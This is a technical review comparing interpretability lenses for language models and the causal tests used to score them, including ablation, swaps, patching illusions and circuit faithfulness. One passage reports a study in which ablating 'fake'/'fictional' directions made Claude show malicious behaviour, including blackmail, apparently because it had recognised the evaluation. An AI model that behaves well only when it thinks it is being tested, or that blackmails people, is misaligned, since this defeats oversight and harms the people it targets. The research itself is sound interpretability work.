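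Li and Janson found that the OCA lens had a much lower predictive loss than the tuned lens in this model. Its loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's loss never fell that low, even at the last layer. The OCA lens also scored higher at every layer on both causal measures (the correlation of influences and the alignment of the two outputs' changes).

A further test on 15 text-classification datasets measured how much more accurate the best intermediate layer is than the model's output. This gain was larger with the OCA lens than with the tuned lens on 12 datasets when the examples in the prompt were correct, and on 11 when they were wrong. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics, the gain with correct examples was 2.9 percentage points with the tuned lens and 18.0 with the OCA lens.

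### Why both can rise together

A lens can predict better either by using information that the model doesn't use, which makes it less faithful, or by doing more of the model's own computation. The OCA lens can hardly do the first, because it learns only a set of constants that are the same for every input.

The two-number example shows when each route is useful. There the output was $y=u+z$, attention supplied $z$ later, and $s$ was a clue that the model didn't use but that had a correlation of 0.8 with $z$. Now suppose that $u$ follows a normal distribution and a later layer squares it, so that $y=u^2+z$. A linear lens can't reproduce the square, so the best one ignores $u$ and relies on $s$.

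| Output | Lens | Reading | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u+z$ | Fitted linear map | $u+0.8s$ | 0.36 |
| $u+z$ | Later layers with constant attention | $u$ | 1 |
| $u^2+z$ | Fitted linear map | $1+0.8s$ | 2.36 |
| $u^2+z$ | Later layers with constant attention | $u^2$ | 1 |

In the first case, the less faithful lens predicts better. In the second, the lens that runs the model's own layers predicts better and also responds to the right number. The GPT-2 result suggests that real models are closer to the second case. The tuned lens apparently loses more by being linear than it gains from clues the model doesn't use.

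The OCA lens may still be a poor way to find intermediate concepts. If the hidden state encodes France and a request for a capital, and a later layer can combine them without further attention, the lens will carry out that step and output "Paris". It will also score well on the causal measures, because they test whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's. Ablating the France direction would make "Paris" less likely in both outputs.

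The causal scores of Gurnee and colleagues instead measure whether the direction that a lens assigns to "France" is the one through which the model uses the concept of France. A lens can do very well on either test without doing well on the other, so saying that it "does well on causal tests" is too vague to be useful.

### Does the 2026 comparison favour the Jacobian lens?

Gurnee and colleagues invented the Jacobian lens and also chose the tests. Every prompt rules out the predicted output as a correct reading, so a lens that ranks the output first can't score at $k=1$. With $K$ at 1,000, however, a lens that ranked the output first and the intermediate concept second would still score 0.90. The tuned lens's near-zero scores on associations and verse mean that it ranked the concept far from the top.

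The prompts limit the conclusion because they only test whether a lens can find a hidden step where one is known to exist. A faithful readout must also avoid naming hidden steps that aren't there, and these prompts don't measure how often a lens makes that mistake on ordinary text.

Intervention tests may also favour a lens built from derivatives. Ignoring normalisation, a small step along the Jacobian lens's direction for a token raises that token's score more, on average over contexts, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Testing whether adding the lens's "spider" direction makes the model say "spider" would therefore be nearly circular.

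The swap test avoids this by scoring a different word, since the "spider" direction isn't chosen for its ability to turn 8 into 6. The ablation score is more vulnerable because the averaged Jacobian favours directions that the later layers amplify. Removing any of the lens's directions, even one for an irrelevant word, might therefore disturb the output more than removing a logit lens direction. Ablating irrelevant words with both lenses would show how much of the twofold difference comes from this effect.

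A result from another model, Minerva-7B, suggests that the effect is not always large. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the false answer changed 22 of 25 outputs. Ablating the lens's direction for an unrelated word changed 3, fewer than the 7 that changed with a random direction.

The recovery score also has no penalty for false positives. Gurnee and colleagues generally report 25 layers per model. If they scored the same 25 here, a lens could show up to 250 different words at $k=10$ and get full credit if one of them was correct. A lens whose list changes from layer to layer therefore has more chances to include the correct word than one that repeats the same words. The tuned lens often repeats words across layers, as it did with "red" on the Mars prompt.

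A lens could pick up the general topic of a prompt and list related words, some of which would match by luck, even though 250 random guesses from tens of thousands of tokens would almost never include the right one. Checking whether the lens also lists the concept that belongs to a different prompt in the same set would measure how often this happens. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false positives in practice and would like data on their rate.

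### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions, where hidden states were unusually large. They had to write new prompts that this weaker model could answer. They scored reading by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. Their baselines were the logit lens, the Chinese word for the concept, and the answer itself.

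The multilingual result held for both reading and swaps, as did the result on misspelt words. The verse and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to a mistake by the experimenters or to the model being less capable. On multi-hop questions, the concept's direction had some effect, but swapping the answer directly always had a larger effect.

Associations scored poorly, but Nanda counts them as a success. The test accepted only one word per prompt, and in the examples he inspected, relevant words ranked much higher than others. The choice of score may also have contributed to the poor result. The harmonic mean of the rank is the inverse of the mean reciprocal rank, so it mostly rewards first places. A lens that ranked the accepted word tenth every time would get a harmonic mean of 10, which looks weak next to a perfect 1. The same lens would get 0.67 under the area score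 with $K$ at 1,000.

The replication therefore supports the claim that the lens can find hidden steps in another company's model, although the lens clearly failed to find them for two of the six kinds of prompt. Nanda's group did not test the tuned lens.

### Other open models

The other 2026 comparisons also leave out the tuned lens. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) excluded it partly because of the results for Claude. So the finding that the best predictor is the worst at recovery comes from only one comparison, although the tuned lens's training objective makes it plausible.

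Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own lens, iLens, resembles the OCA lens. It runs a hidden state through the remaining layers and blocks attention to every other position, but it needs no training because each attention step still processes the position's own vector. It also weakens the layers in the last fifth of the network, which tend to turn a hidden state into a next-token prediction. They wanted the extra computation of a nonlinear lens without that conversion.

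They compared it with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and others on misspellings, multilingual tasks, multi-hop questions, calculations, and prompts with two tasks at once. Their version of pass@10 averages over layers instead of taking the best layer. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the five models they report in detail.

| Model | Multi-hop: logit | Multi-hop: Jacobian | Multi-hop: iLens | All tasks: logit | All tasks: Jacobian | All tasks: iLens |
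|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.3 | 24.5 | 30.3 | 16.2 | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.0 | 30.9 | 26.8 | 21.6 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8 | 11.5 | 25.4 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 19.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.2 | 20.1 | 27.9 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 28.2 |

The Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on multi-hop questions in all five models, but over all tasks it loses in three of them, including Qwen3.5-27B, where it loses by less than a point. Its clear lead on every kind of prompt in Claude did not carry over to these models. It had also lost to the logit lens in GPT-2.

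Different metrics can rank the same lenses differently, even on the same prompts. On Qwen3.5-27B, the logit lens scored slightly higher than the Jacobian lens on pass@10. It also found concepts earlier on average, at 56.5 per cent of the depth against 66.6 per cent. But the Jacobian lens gave the correct concept a higher probability, 5.4 per cent against 1.6 per cent.

Averaging over layers and rewarding early discovery both bias the comparison between lenses. A faithful lens should show a step only in the layers that contain it, so it can't average 100 per cent, while a lens that showed the step in every layer could. Early discovery is ambiguous for iLens in particular, because if a hidden state encodes "spins webs" and the remaining layers can get from there to "spider", iLens will show "spider" at that layer before the model has computed it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define their measure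 as what isolated computation can recover from the state, which includes more than what the state already contains.

False positives may also have inflated scores on the calculation prompts. Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt, scored 62.0, 62.0 and 61.9 per cent on them in three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Such similar scores would be surprising if they reflected what each model had computed. Many models give each digit its own token. In those models, a readout that always listed the ten digits would pass at $k=10$ whenever the hidden step was a single digit.

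The same paper tests how well each lens guides edits to the hidden state. iLens had the highest average in all five models. On Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 27.9 on the change in pass@10, compared with 10.2 for the best method based on the Jacobian lens. The head-start objection applies strongly here, because each iLens edit is a gradient step computed for that prompt to make the new word likely at the output, and the score measures how far that word rises.

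Comparing the other two lenses, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, is fairer because both can use the same editing procedure. Four models appear in both the reading and the editing results. In three of them, the lens that scored better on reading also scored better on editing. In the fourth, Qwen3-4B, the logit lens scored better on reading and the Jacobian lens scored slightly better on editing.

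### Versions of one lens

Yan and colleagues scored variants of the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B, and their results show whether prediction and recovery conflict within a single design. The variants average the Jacobian over different pairs of positions. Each pair consists of the position where a researcher nudges the hidden state and the position where the effect appears. The prediction score is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the lens ranks the actual next token first. The recovery score measures how widely the concept appears in the lens's top ten across layers and positions.

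| Position pairs in the average | Prediction, layers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| 20% with the largest effects | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| 1% with the largest effects | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the strongest fifth of the pairs improved both prediction and recovery, and leaving out effects on the same position hurt both. In the other two rows, prediction improved slightly while recovery fell, which doesn't fit Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the two rise and fall together. Prediction also varied very little, and no variant matched the next token in more than about one layer on average. Since all the variants predict poorly, the table can't show what happens to recovery when a lens predicts well.

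Gurnee and colleagues also found a small disagreement between metrics when they compared variants of their lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stopping the derivative at the second-to-last layer recovered slightly more concepts, while holding attention patterns fixed could increase the effect of ablation.

### Reading without an advantage in intervention

In the Minerva-7B study, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave slightly different results when used to read the model's layers, and the same results when used for ablation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* counts the true answer as present if it reaches a lens's top ten in the layers between 61 and 94 per cent of the depth. Of the 29 prompts that the model answered falsely, the Jacobian lens found the true answer in 25, including all 21 in which the logit lens found it. With only four disagreements, the difference isn't statistically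 significant ($p=0.125$).

The comparison between lenses also depends on the rank threshold. In the four disputed cases, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th in the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st in the logit lens, so a top-25 threshold would have counted all four as successes for both lenses.

For the 25 cases in which the Jacobian lens found the truth, the researchers then ablated each lens's direction for the false answer. By an automatic check, the true answer came back in 13 cases with the Jacobian lens and 12 with the logit lens. This similarity may not contradict the twofold difference in Claude, because the ablated layers are almost exactly those in which the two lenses converge. An intervention in earlier layers might have shown a larger difference.

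The study also tested a probe trained to tell true premises from false ones, which did much worse than the lenses on the causal test. The probe reached 77 per cent accuracy at its best layer, but ablating its direction restored none of the 25 answers. This is partly because each lens direction is for one particular false name, while the probe's is for falsehood in general. There is no obvious reason why removing a general direction would make the model produce the right name.

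The probe also wrongly reported a falsehood in 4 or 5 of 20 prompts with true premises, depending on the layer. The study gives no such figure for the lenses, on the grounds that they produce ranks rather than decisions. But the top-ten threshold turns ranks into decisions, so it should be possible to run an equivalent check with absent answers.

### Best layer, typical layer or all layers together

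*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses lenses to find out what fine-tuning changed. The researchers trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, such as mentioning whales whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and decoded these with a lens. For the whale behaviour, a good lens should rank "whale" near the top of the decoded tokens.

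They scored the target word by its best rank in any layer, its median rank over 24 layers, and its place in a combined list. The combined list orders tokens by

$$\sum_\ell \frac{1}{60+r_\ell},$$

where $r_\ell$ is the token's rank at layer $\ell$. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and nowhere near the top elsewhere gets about 0.02. For the whale model, the three scores gave these results, with lower numbers better:

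| Lens | Best layer | Median layer | Combined list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 48 | 28 |
| Jacobian | 1 | 7 | 43 |
| J++ | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on the target's median rank but loses on the combined list, because it also raises the same unrelated tokens in many layers. These false positives, mostly short function words and fragments here, push the target down in the combined list. They don't affect the median as long as the target ranks well. The Jacobian lens improved the median in 10 of 12 settings but rarely improved the combined rank.

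The best-layer score is the same for all three lenses, because each ranks a whale word first at some layer. The recovery score that Gurnee and colleagues used also takes the best layer, so it can miss differences between lenses at other layers.

The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, beat the logit lens on the combined list in all 12 settings. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages with fitted weights. The weights are fitted to make the lens output the hidden step in a set of practice questions, so a high recovery score on similar questions would partly reflect that training. The fine-tuning test is better evidence for this lens because the practice questions did not involve whales or triggers.

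## When do the causal tests themselves mislead?

A researcher who ablates a direction has to replace the hidden state's value along it with another value, because the hidden state must have some value along every direction. The replacement can also change the output, so a causal score mixes the effect of removing the original value with the effect of inserting the new one.

### Choosing the replacement

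Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage that replacing part of a hidden state can do. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, and spoofing inserts misleading information. If a researcher replaces the France part of a hidden state with the value from a sentence about Japan, the model loses the information about France and gets information about Japan instead. The new value can also clash with the rest of the hidden state, giving later layers a combination that never came up in training.

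Zero ablation replaces a value with zero, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation with its value on another input chosen at random. Optimal ablation, the method behind the OCA lens, uses the constant that does the least damage. None of these replacements depends on the current input, so all four methods delete the same information. If one does more damage than another, the excess must come from the value it inserts.

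Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP, the part of a layer that works on one position at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1 per cent of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of the effect of resampling. So insertion typically accounted for at least two-thirds of a component's apparent importance under mean ablation, and for almost nine-tenths under zero ablation.

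The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant detail and keeps the rest. The rank correlation with the reference importance scores was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

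Lens scores have the same problem. Suppose the values along a direction have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and the output changes by $k$ for each unit of change. The mean squared change in the output is then

$$\text{zero: } k^2(m^2+s^2),\qquad \text{mean: } k^2s^2,\qquad \text{resample: } 2k^2s^2.$$

Two lenses might assign different directions to the same word:

| | Mean | Variance | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resampling |
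|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens A's direction | 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Lens B's direction | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The table sets $k$ to 1. Zero ablation favours Lens A only because zeroing its direction shifts every hidden state by a large amount unrelated to the text. When Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude, they set the value along each direction to zero, so differences in the mean could explain part of the Jacobian lens's twofold lead on ablation. Belrose and colleagues avoided this problem in their search for influential directions by using the mean instead of zero.

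In this linear example, the mean is also the optimal constant. In GPT-2, optimal ablation had only a third of the effect of mean ablation, so later layers respond in a strongly nonlinear way. But a single direction is a much smaller target than a whole attention head, and insertion may do less harm when a researcher edits only a direction.

Ablation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another component. So if ablating a direction barely changes the output, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

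### Swapping the answer instead

A swap inserts information on purpose, so its risks are different. When the spider-to-ant swap changes an answer from 8 to 6, the lens's "spider" direction might contain some "8". The swap would then change the answer directly, and the model might never have used the animal to work it out.

France and Paris show how complete this confusion can be. A swap moves the hidden state along the difference between the new word's direction and the old one's. Suppose that, as Nanda suggested for the champagne prompt, a capital's direction is its country's plus a general "capital city" direction $c$:

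$$v_{\text{Paris}}=v_{\text{France}}+c,\qquad v_{\text{Beijing}}=v_{\text{China}}+c.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$v_{\text{Beijing}}-v_{\text{Paris}}=v_{\text{China}}-v_{\text{France}}.$$

Swapping France for China can push the hidden state in exactly the same direction as swapping Paris for Beijing. If the model answers "Beijing" after the country swap, we can't tell whether it looked up China's capital or the swap overwrote its answer directly. Even when the two swaps push in different directions, the directions for France and Paris may be similar enough for a country swap to act as a weak answer swap.

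The control is to swap the answers as well and compare the effects of the two swaps at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this test on 50 two-step questions. Swapping the intermediate concept put the expected new answer first in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the successful Sonnet trials, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap.

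A swap exchanges the amounts of two directions already in the hidden state, so an answer swap does almost nothing before the model has computed its answer, when there is little "8" or "6" to exchange. If the "spider" direction contained a lot of "8", the answer swap would start working as soon as "spider" appeared. It starts later, which is good evidence that Claude uses the intermediate concept. But a poor lens direction for "8" could also cause part of the delay. Gurnee and colleagues found elsewhere that swaps worked poorly for number words, whose lens directions matched the hidden state badly.

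The same swap of France for China also made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked for each. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps of this kind produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. If the "France" direction worked only because it contained "Paris", the swap would not change the language correctly. But it still could if the direction carried a general sense of Frenchness that the model combines with "capital" or "language" as needed, so this test doesn't replace the comparison by depth.

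On Qwen 3.6 27B, the effect of the intermediate swap on multi-hop questions would have counted as a weak success without a control, but the control, the answer swap, had a larger effect. In some of the prompts that Nanda inspected, the two swaps were about equally effective. Qwen may still use the intermediate step, but these questions couldn't detect it. Questions whose answer is a different kind of thing from the intermediate concept, such as how many legs an animal has, should work better than questions about countries and their capitals.

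### Making a word more likely to appear

Each direction in the logit lens and the Jacobian lens favours a particular word by construction, so an edit along it may change behaviour just by changing what the model writes. For example, Gurnee and colleagues ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in tests of misbehaviour, and the model then showed malicious behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. They take this as evidence that the model had recognised the test. Nanda points out that the edit may instead just stop the model from writing that the situation is fake, and that the response may continue differently without that remark.

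Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never used blackmail, even in responses that did not mention a test. One could check this by banning the same words from the output without changing the hidden states. If the ban changed behaviour as much as the ablation did, the ablation would provide little evidence about the model's reasoning.

Scoring something other than the edited word avoids much of the problem. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, Claude was writing a couplet and planned to end it with "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. In another test, the model had to reply with a single letter to repeat or change an earlier choice. Swapping the lens directions for repeating and switching changed the letter in both cases, although the word "switch" doesn't generally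 favour the letter B. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten strongest lens directions at each position, they also left intact the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

Inaccurate directions also cause trouble, which Nanda expects to be worse for interventions than for reading. Suppose a lens direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction the model really uses. Ablating it removes only $0.7^2$, or 49 per cent, of the concept. A researcher can subtract more of the lens direction until the whole concept is gone, but this adds an irrelevant component about as large as the concept removed, and that component may change the output.

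### Intervention success and coherent text

An edit can also succeed by ruining the text. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, therefore proposed scoring interpretability methods by two things together: how often an intervention produces the intended content, and how coherent the resulting text is. They compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with probes and two other ways of finding directions:

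- Steering vectors are the average difference between hidden states for texts with and without the topic.
- Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, which people or other models then label.

The experiments covered four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and yoga. Each lens edit raised the topic word's score above all the others and converted the scores back into a hidden state with a pseudoinverse. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

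Edits made with the logit lens got the model to talk about a chosen topic about 50 per cent of the time while keeping its text close to normal coherence, and edits made with the tuned lens did so about 60 per cent of the time. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders did much worse, even though every probe had identified its topic with 100 per cent accuracy on new text. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than all of these methods. Stronger edits made the text repetitive with every method, and the lenses repeated the topic word itself, as in a completion that gave the writer's favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga".

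Bhalla and colleagues treat intervention success as a test of whether an explanation is correct. For lenses, this test is nearly circular, since pushing the hidden state along the logit lens's direction for "yoga" should make the model output the word whether or not it represents yoga in that state. The tuned lens results support this objection, because the tuned lens did at least as well as the logit lens in their intervention tests but was the worst of the three lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Claude.

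Edits from the lenses were also nearly at right angles to edits from sparse autoencoders, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses capture upcoming words, while the other methods tend to capture words already in the text. Several directions can evidently steer a model towards the same topic, so success with one doesn't show that the model normally uses it.

The coherence score is still useful, because it exposes edits that work by damaging the model.

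### The subspace patching illusion

An edit can even create a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues studied patching, in which a researcher replaces the value along a direction with the value from another input. They showed that a patch can work by combining two directions, neither of which carries the feature to the output. The disconnected direction varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

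Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It stores three numbers and computes the output $y$ from them:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3.$$

The third number carries the signal. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always zero. If we run the network on $x=1$ and patch in the value from $x=5$ along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, the hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. The patch has the same effect as patching the third number, even though it leaves that number unchanged. The difference in the disconnected number determines the size of the edit, and the edit affects the output through the dormant number.

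The same thing can happen to a lens that reads a clue the model doesn't use. In the earlier two-number example, the model used $u$ and ignored $s$, while the fitted lens read $u+0.8s$. Take two texts with the same $u$ and values of $s$ that differ by 1. Patching along the lens's direction changes $u$, and therefore the output, by about 0.49. British spelling appears to affect the output, but only because the patch converted a difference in $s$ into a change in $u$.

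Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. The feature was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They used DAS to find the most effective direction for patching this feature, once inside the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched again. In the table, a reduction of 100 per cent means the average gap between the two names' scores disappeared.

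| What they patched | Reduction in the score gap, % | Answers changed to the other name, % |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a clear effect, although patching the whole MLP had none in the intended direction. The MLP can have many disconnected directions because it maps 3,072 internal numbers to 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for people who use lenses, but the two-number example shows that the illusion can still occur there.

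Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such cases as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check for disconnected parts can also reject good directions. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part from the direction of the third number leaves only 20 per cent of the patch's effect.

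That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. When rescaled to length 1, the trimmed direction has the whole effect, but so does the trimmed version of the misleading direction. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of the effect, twice as much as the good one. The check can't distinguish the two in this network, whose output responds to only one direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

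Wu and colleagues also argue that researchers have found nothing if their patch changes 4.2 per cent of answers, however much it changes the score gap. A model can lose half of a slight preference for one name without changing its answer. But the preference in this task was usually strong, with odds of about 33 to 1 for the average gap. Reducing that gap by 46.7 per cent would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial shift, though not enough to change the answer. Still, neither group would conclude that GPT-2 normally stores the name's position in this MLP direction.

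Wu and colleagues also object to a test in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, because such a direction may only learn to return the answer it was trained on. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. This would catch directions that fit one pair by accident, but not a disconnected direction that varies with the feature in every prompt.

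A more direct check is to block the route the effect is thought to take. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept from average hidden states, without using a lens. They split each direction into a part that a few Jacobian lens directions could express and a remainder. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens part produced the expected new answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's lens directions at their normal values, the success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore passed through the lens directions, probably because later layers recomputed the concept.

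### When a score prefers the worse mechanism

Even a test with no misleading direction can rank candidates wrongly, because disabling part of a model changes the conditions in which the rest operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that supposedly perform a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals outside it and measuring the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. They treat a low divergence as high faithfulness.

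Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Across four automatic search methods and four tasks in pretrained language models, the score misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs when they resampled the signals outside the circuit. Pooled across methods, the rate was 18.0 per cent for resampling, 27.6 per cent for mean ablation and 41.2 per cent for zero ablation.

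The higher rates for mean and zero ablation partly reflect a mismatch between the two tests, because the test on new prompts also replaced the outside signals by resampling. The faithfulness score compares whole distributions, while the test on new prompts mostly counts matching answers. Measures of these two kinds, such as KL and top-1 agreement, can disagree even without an intervention. Under resampling, the preferred circuit did only about one or two percentage points worse on average.

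To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 sets of signals per pair. In 96 pairs, they found a set that reversed the wrong ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Some reversals could be luck because they tried so many sets, and running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how many. Still, the result supports their view that changes to the signals outside the circuits contribute to the errors.

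The study concerns circuits and didn't test any lens. Most lens tests edit a few directions and leave the rest of the model running normally, so they disturb the model much less than circuit tests do. The OCA lens and iLens are closer to circuit tests because both cut off information from other positions throughout the later layers.

Using several scores isn't a complete safeguard. Geng and colleagues also scored the circuits by differences in logits and in probabilities. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, about 8 per cent.

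### Controls for a lens test

Researchers usually control for general damage by removing a random direction, but the control edit has to be as large as the lens edit. In a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, the component along a random direction is typically about one sixty-fourth of the vector's length. Removing it changes almost nothing, so nearly any lens direction would look important by comparison. A fair control adds a random vector as long as the change made by the lens edit. Gurnee and colleagues used control edits of matched size in a test that ablated lens directions while Claude described its own stream of consciousness. The lens ablation sharply reduced the language of experience in the descriptions, and the matched edits left it near its normal level.

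In a test for a hidden step, the more important control is swapping the answer's direction instead of the intermediate concept's. The two swaps should be compared at each layer separately, because the answer swap ought to work better near the output even in a model that does use the intermediate concept. An average over all layers could hide the layers where the intermediate swap works better.

Testing every lens with zero, mean and resample ablation shows whether the lenses' ranking depends on what replaces the ablated activation. If one lens ranks first only under zero ablation, the activations along its directions may simply have large averages. An optimal constant is also easy to fit for a single direction, since it is one number.

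The last control is to test on prompts that weren't used to choose the direction, layers or strength. A search over 25 layers and ten strengths covers 250 settings, and the best of them can look impressive by chance. Nanda's group had a similar problem when they steered Qwen away from lens tokens that seemed to mark ambiguous sentences. They used two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, picked because the tokens were prominent there, and for each prompt they chose the strongest steering that left the text coherent. Qwen then recognised puns and rhymes less often, but Nanda calls the result preliminary, partly because steering may just be breaking the model. A stronger test would fix the strength in advance and try it on new puns.
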